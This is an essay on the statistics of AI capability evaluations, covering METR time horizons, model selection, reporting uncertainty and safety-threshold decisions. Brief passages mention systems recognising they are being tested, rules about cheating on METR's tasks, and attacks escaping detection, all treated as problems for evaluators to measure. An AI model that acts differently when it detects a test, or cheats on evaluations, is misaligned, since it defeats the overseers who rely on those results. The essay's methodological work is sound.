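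Longer tasks are the more direct remedy, and METR released an updated suite in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as evidence about systems that could accelerate AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent systems, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week.

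Adding week-long tasks gives the curve data where it had none, but their recorded lengths are harder to check. Paying several professionals to spend a week on each task is expensive, and the lengths of the new tasks are at least partly estimates. If those estimates are as noisy as the earlier ones, one in five will be wrong by more than a factor of 4. For a task recorded as 40 hours, that means a true length below 10 hours or above 160.

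The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, and the results differed from those on automatically graded tasks. METR asked systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer horizon on software tasks would not have predicted either result, because the original suite contained only tasks that a program could grade.

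## Choosing and defending the level of detail

METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from about 8 to 12 hours, depending on the shape of the fitted curve. Any evaluator who publishes one number has made a modeling choice of this kind. Evaluators can use the procedure below to justify that choice with reasons other people can check.

1. Name the decision that the result will inform, and the quantity on which that decision depends.
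2. Start with the simplest measurement model that estimates this quantity and reflects the design of the test, including any groups of related items.
3. Add one feature at a time, so that any change in the result has a known cause.
4. Test each version on whole groups of data left out of the fit.
5. Check that the data can identify each new parameter, which means that they clearly favour some of its values over others.
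6. Compare the conclusions from every version that passes these tests.

### How much detail the decision needs

The same data can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. According to METR's list of limitations, the most important result of its original study was the growth rate of time horizons, not the horizon of any particular system. That rate hardly depends on whether GPT-2, a 2019 system, had a horizon of half a second or 3 seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about six years later with a horizon of 56 minutes. From those two systems alone, the doubling time is 172 days with the lower figure for GPT-2 and 216 days with the higher one, so a sixfold error in GPT-2's horizon changes the growth rate by only about a quarter.

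A curve with two adjustable numbers can be good enough for estimating the growth rate but not for someone who wants to delegate work. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to detect. Someone delegating those tasks depends on the top of the curve, where a few failures on easy tasks matter most.

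A rough estimate of how much a feature would change the results can save the work of adding it. METR found that dropping its shortest tasks from the fit changed the horizons by less than 10%. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 already spans a factor of 12, so few decisions could depend on a difference that small.

### Simplicity and predictive accuracy

Since extra detail almost always improves the fit, fit alone cannot decide how much to include. Philosophers traditionally held that the data cannot determine the form of a curve, and that simplicity, prior beliefs or background theory must settle it. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, argued that the data can help after all. They relied on a result from 1973 by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a fitted model will predict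 new data of the same kind:

estimated predictive score = best log-likelihood − k

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed results, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The Akaike Information Criterion (AIC) multiplies the score, log-likelihood − k, by −2, so a lower AIC is better. Each extra parameter lets the model fit chance patterns in the data, and subtracting k corrects for the expected effect on the score. This argument for simpler models does not assume that they are truer or more elegant.

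For example, fitting METR's curves to 20 systems takes 40 parameters if each system has its own horizon and slope, and 21 if each has its own horizon but all share one slope. Separate slopes therefore score better under Akaike's formula only if they raise the log-likelihood by more than 19. If they raise it by 10, the shared slope has the better estimated score by 9 points.

The formula depends on assumptions that evaluations often violate, such as the independence of results. If a system attempts every task eight times and all eight results always agree, the apparent gain in log-likelihood is eight times too large. A gain of 5 would look like a gain of 40 and exceed the threshold of 19.

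Forster and Sober also raised the sub-family problem, a difficulty for their own argument. Suppose an evaluator fits the standard curve to Opus 4.6, gets a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, and then proposes a "new" model with those two values fixed. The new model fits exactly as well and has no adjustable parameters, so Akaike's formula prefers it, although only the label has changed. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* replies that trading fit against simplicity leads to good inferences only among models that someone has a positive reason, independent of the current data, to consider.

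One of METR's alternative curves never predicts more than 99.5% success. METR took the idea of a ceiling from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. That is an independent reason for having a ceiling, though METR admits that it did not consider the exact value carefully. An evaluator who tried twenty ceilings and kept the one that fit best could not count it as a fixed number.

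Other philosophers doubt that simpler models are better in general. *The Material Theory of Induction* uses Akaike's criterion to argue that no universal principle of parsimony exists and that appeals to simplicity are indirect appeals to background facts. For example, using one shared slope is reasonable assuming all the systems fail in broadly similar ways as tasks get longer. If a developer released a system that was nearly perfect up to some length and useless beyond it, that assumption would fail, and the shared slope would be a poor description no matter how many parameters it saved.

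The size of the penalty is also debatable. Akaike's formula (AIC) subtracts 1 for each parameter, while the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations, or about 3.6 with 1,324 observations. Forster (2002), in *The new science of simplicity*, concludes that no single criterion is best in all conditions. AIC does better than BIC when extra complexity removes a lot of systematic error, and worse when it removes little. Since an evaluator rarely knows in advance which case applies, a direct test of prediction is a better way to choose between models when there are enough data.

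### Leaving out whole groups

Cross-validation is such a test, but the result depends on what the evaluator leaves out. METR's tasks come in families of up to 20 similar tasks. If an evaluator leaves out one task from a family of 16, the measurement model is still fitted to the other 15. A model with a separate success rate for every family would then score well, even though it could not predict anything about a new family. The evaluator should choose what to leave out based on the intended use, leaving out whole families for a claim about new kinds of task and the most recent systems for a forecast.

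For each pairing of a system and a task family, METR refitted the curve without that system's attempts at tasks in the family, then predicted the results of those attempts. It compared about a dozen methods by squared error and by a measure that penalises confident mistakes more heavily, weighting each family in proportion to the square root of its size.

One slope shared by all systems predicted best on both measures. METR had first tried pulling each system's slope towards the average, and predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger. The strongest possible pull gives every system the same slope. METR concludes that the noise from estimating a separate slope for each system outweighs the benefit.

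For Opus 4.6, the simpler version lowers the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 8.4 and raises the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about 96. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every system, roughly a fifth, so publishing the 80% horizon as well would add no information about how the systems differ.

This is good evidence that less detail can be better, but it doesn't show that 8.4 hours is the correct horizon. The test averages over tasks of all lengths, and the suite has few long ones, so a method can get the best score mostly by predicting short and medium tasks well. Several other methods came close, including the standard logistic curve, the version with a ceiling, the Weibull curve and a local smoothing method that assumes no particular equation. The test can't show which method's estimates are better at lengths where METR has little data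 to leave out.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports the less demanding comparison behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares an S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, using ten-fold cross-validation, which leaves out a tenth of the data at a time. The mean squared error was 0.0098 for the S-curve and 0.0095 for the clipped line, or typical errors of 9.9 and 9.7 percentage points. AIC and BIC were both better for the S-curve, by 18. Both versions have 253 parameters, so the penalties cancel and the gap reflects only fit. The clipped line fits slightly worse but predicts held-out data slightly better, and the difference is too small to matter.

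The S-curve's AIC value implies a mean squared error of about 0.0051 on the scores used to fit it, or a typical error of 7.1 points. But the squared error was nearly twice as large on scores left out of the fit. A harder test would leave out all of one developer's scores on a benchmark together, because they may share a harness and its errors.

### Whether the data can identify a new parameter

Some parameters have no unique best value. In the Epoch equation, doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding 10 to every capability and difficulty. The researchers therefore fixed the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 1 and its difficulty at 0. This sets only the zero point and unit of the scale, and the differences between systems keep their meaning.

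Weak identification does more harm because the software still returns an answer. Suppose every system tested on a hard new benchmark has a capability of about 2.5 and scores about 2%. Many combinations of slope and difficulty fit those scores perfectly.

| Slope | Difficulty | Predicted score at capability 2.5 | Predicted score at capability 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2% | 13% |
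| 4 | 3.5 | 2% | 53% |

The data determine the present score but neither of the two parameters, so the forecast for a stronger system ranges from 5% to 53%. The researchers behind the index recognise this problem and expect their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks to be somewhat too high, because most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

An evaluator can detect weak identification by fixing the new parameter at several values, refitting the other parameters each time, and comparing the fits. If the conclusion changes but the fit hardly does, the data don't determine the conclusion. Regularization will always produce a single answer, but here that answer comes from the penalty, so the evaluator should vary the penalty's strength and see how far the answer moves. More runs on the same tasks usually won't help. In the example, the evaluator needs results from systems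 with a wider range of capabilities.

### Reasons of evidence and reasons of convenience

In its list of limitations, METR gives four reasons for using a curve with only two parameters. The 80% horizon was originally an afterthought, METR wanted an easily understood method, the suite had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters, and anything more elaborate would take too long to compute.

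The shortage of tasks is the only reason that bears on whether the simpler curve is more accurate. METR's later test supports it, because the data were not enough to estimate even one slope per system well. METR also tried a monotone spline, a flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer, but did not list it among the methods that predicted about as well as the standard one. METR had earlier recommended this type of curve to anyone who wants to measure higher success rates and has a large enough benchmark. The result is consistent with that recommendation, which applies only if there are more tasks.

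Using a simple model to save computing time is a matter of convenience and doesn't show that the model is accurate. METR's pipeline fits about 300,000 curves, mostly for the bootstrap intervals. If fitting a more detailed model took 10 seconds per curve, the full set would take 35 days on one processor but less than 9 hours on a hundred. A Bayesian model would avoid most of the repetition, because one fit produces a distribution of plausible horizons. Slow computation can justify using a simple method for routine updates, but an evaluator can at least run the slower method once for the most important system.

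Ease of understanding is a better reason to choose a simple model. Outsiders found and discussed problems in METR's method partly because they could reproduce a two-parameter curve. But while simplicity makes a curve easier to check and explain, it doesn't make it accurate. Evaluators can often use a richer model for the estimate and the simple one to explain it, as long as the two agree.

The 80% horizon was an afterthought, but that doesn't excuse any inaccuracy in it. Once readers started using it to make decisions about delegation, METR became responsible for making it accurate. METR has since studied how sensitive it is to the choice of curve.

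*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a different kind of reason for describing each system with one capability number. The researchers knew that capabilities do not really reduce to one number, but methods for combining separate benchmarks were largely untested, and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would be informative. That is a good reason to start simple, but it applies only until the first results are in. After that, the single number has to be justified by how well it works for a particular purpose.

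Using a single number has some support for measuring a trend. The researchers refitted the index on 100 random selections of benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 capability units a year, close to the main estimate of 0.55, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The growth rate therefore doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks, though every selection came from the same collection and would share any bias in it. The case for a single number is weaker for choosing between systems with different strengths, because three factors predicted better than one number in some of Zhu's tests.

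Because item-level results are often unavailable, the researchers also had to choose between covering a wide range of benchmarks and analyzing a few in detail, and they chose the wide range. A critic would have to show that analyzing fewer benchmarks in more detail answers the same question better.

### The case for richer models with regularization

A model's parameter count can overstate its risk of overfitting. A regularized model can include a separate slope for every system but pull the slopes towards a common value through partial pooling, so that each differs from that value only as far as the data support. Defenders of rich models argue that evaluators should include every feature that is likely to exist and let regularization control the noise, because leaving a feature out means assuming that its effect is exactly zero.

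A small calculation shows when this works. Suppose each system's slope, estimated from its own data alone, has a standard error of 0.2. The table gives the expected squared error of the slope estimate under three methods, assuming the evaluator knows the average slope and the true spread of slopes between systems.

| Standard deviation of the true slopes | Separate slopes | One shared slope | Partial pooling |
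|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.028 |

Partial pooling has the smallest error in both rows. In the first row, where the true slopes differ little, its error is slightly smaller than the shared slope's and one-fifth that of separate slopes. Each system's own data determine only a fifth of its pooled slope, so the 20 pooled slopes count as about four free parameters. In the second row, where the true slopes differ a lot, the shared slope has the largest error of the three, and the pooled slopes count as about 14 free parameters.

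METR's result seems to match the first row, since prediction kept improving until the slopes were equal. This fits the arguments for both regularized and simple models, because METR began with a separate slope for each system, strengthened the pull toward a common slope, and used left-out data to choose how strong to make it. An evaluator who used only a shared slope would have reached the same estimate without knowing that separate slopes predicted less well. By contrast, the estimates from Hardy and colleagues' more elaborate model predicted rankings on unseen benchmarks better than simple averages did.

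Regularization has weaknesses too. The evaluator must choose the value that the penalty pulls estimates towards, and METR considers the average easier to justify than zero, which it used earlier. The true spread between systems is also unknown in practice, and a handful of systems is too few to estimate it well. The errors in the table are averages over many systems, and pooling can still give a misleading estimate for an exceptional one.

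METR has not yet fully explored several richer models, including ones that let tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones, let a task's difficulty for AI systems differ from the time people take to do it, or use the attempts in which people failed a task. METR knows the data well and thinks such models are relatively unlikely to move the horizons outside the existing intervals, but this is a judgement rather than a test result.

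### When added detail increases uncertainty

Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, argue that adding detail to a model of a physical or social process usually makes its estimates more uncertain when nobody can check the model against data, although people often expect the reverse. Their examples include the spread of an epidemic and the leakage of nuclear waste. Each process added to the model brings parameters whose values are uncertain, and the parameters interact.

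They use two measures of a model's "effective dimensions". The first is the number of parameters that each account for more than 5% of the variance in the result, alone or in combination with others. The second is the order of interaction needed to explain 99% of the variance. The order is one if the parameters' separate effects are enough, two if interactions between pairs are also needed, and so on.

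An invented forecast of harm from an AI system shows both measures at work. Suppose that

successful attacks = number of attempts × success rate per attempt × share that escape detection

and that each factor is independent and has a standard deviation equal to half its mean. An evaluator who treats one factor as uncertain and the others as known gets a forecast with a standard deviation of 50% of its mean. With two uncertain factors, the figure is 75%, and with all three it is 98%. In the last case, the factors' separate effects explain 79% of the variance, and adding their interactions in pairs brings the total to 98.4%. Since that is still short of 99%, both effective dimensions are three.

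Puy and colleagues tested the pattern on more than two million artificial models, built at random from 13 types of equation. Uncertainty tended to rise as they added parameters and activated interactions among them. One of the real models they examined follows radioactive material from a waste store to drinking water. The number of influential parameters in it rose from one at the store to six at the end, and uncertainty increased most where the material passes from the surrounding buffer into the rock. They conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer, because the dose that people would receive is too hard to predict.

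*How a quest for mathematical truth and complex models can lead to useless predictions*, a popular article in The Conversation, argues at the end that modellers who say detail improves accuracy now bear the burden of proof.

The most important reply is that a narrow answer from a simple model may be falsely precise. In the invented forecast, the evaluator who allowed for one uncertain factor got the narrowest result only by treating the other two as known. If those two are also uncertain, 98% is the figure to report. Puy and colleagues would largely agree. They describe their position as "model responsibly" rather than "simple is beautiful", and they accept that detail is useful for exploring what a set of assumptions implies.

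The result also covers only models without validation data, in which the uncertainty of each parameter comes from outside the model. A benchmark analysis has data, so a new term can explain variation that would otherwise count as noise, as the term for individual questions did in Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six systems. Even without data, more detail does not always increase the uncertainty in a model's output. Adding vaccination to one of the epidemic models raised its effective dimensions but barely changed that uncertainty.

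In AI evaluation, the warning applies mainly after the test, when someone uses a success rate to forecast economic effects or harm. An evaluator can check the success rate against test results, but may have none for checking estimates of the number of attackers or their chance of escaping detection. A rule based on the measured success rate avoids those uncertain steps, much as a limit at the buffer does. However, the success rate is less directly related to what the public cares about.

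### What a good fit leaves open

Forecasts depend on the measurement model's assumption about how ability grows over time, which present data may not test. The Bayesian reanalysis behind the dispute over METR's 80% horizon also fitted four shapes for this growth: a straight line, two curves that bend upwards, and one that levels off. It scored each shape by leaving out one result at a time and summing the log probabilities that the model gave to the omitted results. The four scores were within about 6 points of one another, and the average squared error of the predictions was 0.067 for all four. Yet the curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually do.

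A METR researcher replied that data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably be evidence against some of the shapes. The reanalysis was then extended to the older systems, and the scores were within about 3 points of one another.

Such close scores are less surprising than they look, because the reanalysis gives each system its own ability, and the system's results on other tasks determine that ability well. The shape of the long-term trend then has little effect on the prediction of one missing result. A fairer test of the shapes would leave out the latest systems entirely and predict their performance from earlier systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a forecast of this kind, in which a straight line fitted to frontier capabilities up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's capabilities, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. One such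 test isn't enough to choose between shapes, and too few frontier systems are released each year to allow many more.

Even among steady exponential trends, the choice of starting year matters a great deal. METR published three doubling times with its January 2026 suite, and the last column of the table applies each to a 12-hour horizon.

| Systems included in the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
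|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 209 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 83 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 43 hours |

The calculation for the first row is 12 × 2^(365/88.6). The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which would give a forecast between 58 and 128 hours. The other two trends give forecasts outside that range, so here the choice of starting year matters more than the chance error in any one trend. After two years, the highest of the three forecasts would be 23 times the lowest.

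Someone who believes that reasoning models changed the pace of progress has a reason to start the trend in 2024, but the trend then depends on fewer systems and is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task suite, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest systems.

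A trend in which progress speeds up is even harder to estimate. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 131/0.1, or 1,310 days, so the horizon would become infinite in about three and a half years. If each doubling takes 5% less time, that happens after about seven years, and if the doubling time stays constant, it never happens. But the first three doublings take a total of 355 days with the 10% reduction, 374 with the 5% reduction and 393 with a constant doubling time, and METR's estimates are much too imprecise to distinguish schedules a few weeks apart. METR's list of limitations cites a published forecasting model in which changing a parameter of this kind can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

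Fitting the same results more carefully will not settle such a question. The evaluator can look for evidence about causes, such as planned spending on computing or the effect of AI tools on research, or wait for results from more systems. Until the question is settled, the evaluator should state the assumed shape of the trend alongside the forecast number.

### Combining several measurement models

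When several reasonable versions survive the tests, the evaluator can average them. Suppose three measurement models give horizons of 12, 9 and 8 hours for the same system. Each has a standard error of 0.35 on the scale of natural logarithms, which suits quantities whose errors are factors instead of fixed amounts. These values are invented. Alone, the first model gives a 95% interval of

12 × e^(±1.96 × 0.35) = 6 to 24 hours

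With equal weights, the centre is the average on the logarithmic scale, which is the cube root of 12 × 9 × 8, or 9.5 hours. The variance has two parts, the average variance within the models and the variance between their estimates:

0.35² + 0.029 = 0.1515

The square root of the variance is 0.39, and the approximate 95% interval is 4.4 to 20 hours. Differences between the models contribute only about a fifth of the variance. Averaging the models slightly increased the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end, and it moved the interval down because two of the three models give lower horizons than the first.

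Whether the choice of model matters depends on the decision. If a company will act when the horizon exceeds 4 hours, the probability that it will act is about 99% with either the first model or the average. If the threshold is 16 hours, the probability is about 21% with the first model and 9% with the average. Defending the first model is then worth the effort, because switching to the average more than halves the probability.

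Puy and colleagues averaged in a similar way when they estimated the water needed to irrigate a crop. Researchers have about 50 equations for one of the steps, and two of the most common can give results that differ by a factor of 2 or more. For each simulation, they picked one of those two at random. The result was much more uncertain than with either equation alone, and they argue that anyone who uses only one equation overlooks an important source of error.

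Equal weights are only a starting point. A model that clearly predicts left-out groups better should get more weight, and one that predicts them very badly should get none. The evaluator also has to check for near-copies, because adding two slight variants of the 8-hour model to the example would lower the centre from 9.5 to 8.9 hours without any new evidence. Averaging makes sense only if the models estimate the same quantity, so METR's three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol shouldn't be combined, since each uses a different rule about cheating.

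The average covers only the models that the evaluator included. If all three models in the example use the same recorded task lengths, and errors in those lengths make every horizon 30% too high, the average will also be 30% too high. The interval will not widen to reflect this error, because all three models share it.

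## Reporting an uncertain result and deciding on it

An evaluator has to describe in words whatever the intervals leave out, such as errors shared by every fitted model, the effects of the harness and prompt wording, and the kinds of task missing from the test. Suppose a developer announces:

> System X solves 84.3% of real-world software problems and has overtaken system Y.

The invented test behind this sentence had 300 repair tasks, five from each of 60 open-source Python projects, and each system made four runs at each task. The developer could have written:

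> In harness H (version 2.1, no internet access, up to 2 million tokens per run), system X solved 84% of 300 software-repair tasks, averaged over four runs per task. For similar tasks from similar projects, the 95% interval is 79% to 89%, using standard errors clustered by project. On the same tasks, X scored 3 points higher than Y (95% interval −1 to 7), so the test does not establish which is better. These intervals cover the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, but not prompt wording, the choice of harness or faulty tasks. In a second harness, X scored 79%. Using a multilevel model instead of the plain average changed the 84% to 83% (79% to 87%). All the tasks came from Python projects with automatic tests, so the result does not extend to other languages or to work that a program cannot grade.

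The phrase "similar tasks from similar projects" specifies the estimand. NIST argues that explicitly defining the measure of accuracy makes both the result and its uncertainty clearer, whichever measure the evaluator chooses. If the within-item variance is 0.044, choosing benchmark accuracy would reduce the margin from 5 points to about 1. "84%, give or take 1 point" would be correct for these 300 tasks, but most readers would take it as a claim about software repair in general.

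The second version drops the decimal place, which is meaningless with a margin of 5 points. It also keeps the 79% from the second harness separate, since two harnesses are too few to estimate how much scores vary between harnesses. The two scores have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, but a 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 1.6 points to more than 100.

Few people will read the whole paragraph, so the headline could be "about 84% on Python repair tasks in one harness, give or take 5 points", with the other details beside it. METR came close to this standard with GPT-5.6 Sol. It published three time horizons, gave the scoring rule for each, and said it considered none of them robust.

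### The Evaluation Card

Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card has four entries:

1. **Meaning of capability.** The evaluator states what a higher score means, such as a larger share of correct answers or better mastery of a named skill.
2. **Task structure.** The evaluator states whether the tasks fall into groups or depend on separate skills.
3. **Sources of systematic variation.** The evaluator lists which conditions the test averaged over and which it held fixed.
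4. **Robustness checks.** Where feasible, the evaluator repeats the analysis with other plausible measurement models and tries to explain any differences.

The third entry is probably the most useful to an outsider. In their own experiment, Jo and Wilson averaged over questions and rewordings. They kept the sampling settings fixed, did not let the systems reason at length or choose the best of several answers, and put no long conversation before the questions. From this, a reader can see that the scores may not apply to a system in the middle of a long chat.

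The available data limit what an evaluator can put on the card. A plain average needs no extra data, an item response model needs calibrated item parameters, and a skill model needs strong assumptions about which items test which skills. The card has no separate entry for the number of runs or the interval method, so an evaluator has to report those alongside the card.

Some engineers object that benchmarks are tools for fast development and need no theory of capability. An average is easy to explain and to calculate consistently. On this view, exactly what a benchmark measures matters little as long as its scores correlate with later performance or with developers' intuition. Jo and Wilson reply that such benchmarks are legitimate, but that evaluators who use them still make assumptions about which variation is meaningful and which is noise. Writing these assumptions down need not delay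 anyone, and it makes other people less likely to misinterpret the results when they use them for another purpose.

The objection is reasonable when a developer is choosing between two versions of the same system. Both versions are tested on the same prompts, so much of the shared error cancels, and the developer can reverse a wrong choice the next day. The objection is much weaker once the score is reported in an announcement or used in a safety decision. The correlation with later performance is also an empirical claim that can fail. In the study of warmer language models, errors rose but benchmark scores hardly changed.

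Other critics say that a benchmark should above all predict real outcomes, such as safety incidents or user satisfaction. Jo and Wilson agree that performance in use is the final test, but argue that an explicit model of capability clarifies what the benchmark should predict. An explicit model also helps the evaluator look for the cause when a prediction fails.

### What official guidance requires

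NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a guide called NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, as an initial public draft open for comment until 31 March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published its *Best Practice* for third-party evaluators in July 2026. That document still links to the January draft of AI 800-2, so anyone who cites AI 800-2 should name the version. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

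| Guidance | Status | Main points on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary; initial public draft | Report confidence intervals or standard errors, and limit claims to what the benchmark supports |
| International Network | Best-practice document | Report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals; make several runs per item; use power analysis where possible |
| EU code, Safety and Security Chapter, Appendix 3 | Commitment for developers who sign the chapter | Demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |

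*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft of AI 800-2 recommends intervals or standard errors. According to Princeton University's more detailed comment, the draft's statistical section separates variation between runs from variation due to the choice of items. It also warns that the analysis may not account for prompt format or the task environment, although both can shift results. Evaluators should consider publishing item-level results, which would let readers calculate paired differences and apply their own mix of tasks.

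It is useful to disclose that an interval omits the effect of prompt format, but readers also need to know how large that effect might be. Princeton's researchers therefore want evaluators to vary the prompts and the environment and report how much performance changes. They also want reports to include worst cases and the severity of failures, and to distinguish systems that work under human supervision from systems that act alone. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to work under supervision but not to act alone.

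The July document covers uncertainty intervals in one sentence, in a list of common problems under "Debug the evaluation". It does not cover interpreting results or evaluating agents, though many of its practices also apply to agent evaluations. It is more helpful on what to do before and during a test. For example, evaluators should record which company's servers ran the system, because providers may run the same network with different context lengths or numerical precision. They should also report any sign that the system recognised the test, though a system may recognise a test without mentioning it.

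The International Network's document suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80% of the items to tune prompts and the other 20 to 30% for the final evaluation, so that no item is used for both. This makes intervals wider. On a benchmark of 200 items, a quarter is only 50, and the standard error for a score of 80% doubles from 2.8 to 5.7 points. The document calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more. If 40 items are enough for tuning, the other 160 give a standard error of 3.2 points.

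The three EU requirements cover more than statistical uncertainty. Internal validity means the result is correct for the conditions of the test, and a standard error is only part of the evidence for it. External validity means the result also holds under real conditions, which no interval calculated from the test data alone can establish. Reproducibility means someone else can repeat the test and get a consistent result, though that result can still be wrong.

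### Deciding at a threshold

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any system that succeeds in more than 5% of attempts at a certain kind of attack. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 independent attempts that all fail. At a true rate of 5%, the chance of 59 failures in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%, while the chance of 58 is still 5.1%.

The table shows how other results of 59 runs compare with the threshold. Each end of the range is a one-sided 95% bound.

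| Successes in 59 runs | Plausible success rates | Position relative to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4.95% | Wholly below |
| 1 | 0.1% to 7.8% | Across |
| 6 | 4.5% to 19% | Across |
| 7 | 5.7% to 21% | Wholly above |

One to six successes leave the question open. This will happen often even with fairly safe systems, because a system with a true success rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of failing all 59 runs.

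An evaluator who sees one success may want to continue testing. A plan that allowed one success from the start would need 93 runs. But if the evaluator plans 59 runs and extends to 93 only after seeing a single success, a system with a true rate of 5% gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%. The evaluator should therefore fix the stopping rule before the first run.

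What to do about an open result depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. A false alarm means adding safeguards that the system didn't need, and a missed danger means leaving out safeguards that it did need. If F is the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed danger and p the probability that the true rate is above the threshold, adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (F + M)

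If all success rates are equally plausible before the test, p is about 4.6% after 59 failures and 19% after 58 failures and one success. The same results can then justify different actions:

| Cost of a missed danger | Add safeguards if p exceeds | After no successes | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times a false alarm | 20% | No | No, but only just |
| 10 times | 9% | No | Yes |
| 50 times | 2% | Yes | Yes |

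In the last row, the developer should add safeguards even though the interval is entirely below the threshold. The values of p depend on the prior, which here gives a 95% chance that the rate is above 5%. That is pessimistic if similar systems have always failed, so the evaluator should also show the result with another reasonable prior.

When the interval crosses the threshold, the developer can also add safeguards temporarily and keep testing. This makes sense when the safeguards are easy to remove and there is budget for more runs. The developer bears most of the burden of false alarms, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a missed danger, which is a good reason to agree on the threshold and the decision rule before the test. The glossary of the International Network's document describes preregistration as best practice, with evaluators documenting and approving the experiments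 and draft reports before they start setting up the system for testing.

A bound from 59 failures applies only to the tasks, harness, budget and safeguards in the test. A better prompt or ten times the budget could raise the success rate above 5% without contradicting the result. A 5% threshold may also be too high, because an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at that success rate has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

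### The classification of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is the highest level. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In September, it designated the system Critical.

"Cannot rule out" is a claim about the upper end of the range consistent with the evidence, and weak evidence is enough to support it. After three failures in three attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 63%, so an evaluator who stopped there could rule out very little. The phrase could describe a system that performed alarmingly well or one that nobody had tested much. Readers need the number of attempts and the lower bound to tell the difference.

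A designation depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the evidence. If a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm, a company could reasonably choose the higher level when the probability of danger is 20 or 30%. The September designation is therefore not a measurement of Astra's success rate. The change from August also doesn't establish that the system became more capable, since new test results or a different view of those consequences could also explain it.

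The threshold is hard to test statistically because the April 2025 version of the framework defines the Critical level in words rather than numbers. One part of the definition is the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. More runs would narrow the interval for success on each target, but they would not settle how many targets count as "many" or how often the AI has to succeed.

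Readers can check such a classification only if the developer publishes the tests it used to represent the definition, their results, and the results that would have led to the opposite decision. They also need the number of runs, an uncertainty interval and a list of untested conditions, which they can look for beside each classification in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new system.

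### Reading a news report about a benchmark

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI developed it with NIST's AI centre, CAISSI (until recently called CAISI). Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%.

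If the questions are independent and each is either right or wrong, the standard error for 67% on 600 questions is 1.9 points, which gives a rough 95% interval of 63% to 71% for generalized accuracy. The best of 30 scores is also biased upward, as the best of several prompts is. This bias would average about 4 points if all 30 models were equally good and their errors were independent, but it is probably smaller because all the models answered the same questions. The 17-point gap between the best models and the typical one is too large to be due to chance.

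It is less clear what the scores imply about danger. One aim was to study uplift, the extra help a novice gets from an AI system. A model's accuracy on a set of questions doesn't measure uplift directly, because it doesn't show what the novice could have done without the model. The International Network's document defines human uplift studies as comparisons with a status quo such as an internet search, and leaves them out of scope. Official guidance on these studies is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence, announced a first draft in November and invited comments until 22 February.

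Scale has kept the data private to guard against memorised answers, so outsiders can't look for faulty questions. They have to rely on the expert review that Scale describes, or on an independent reviewer with access to the questions.

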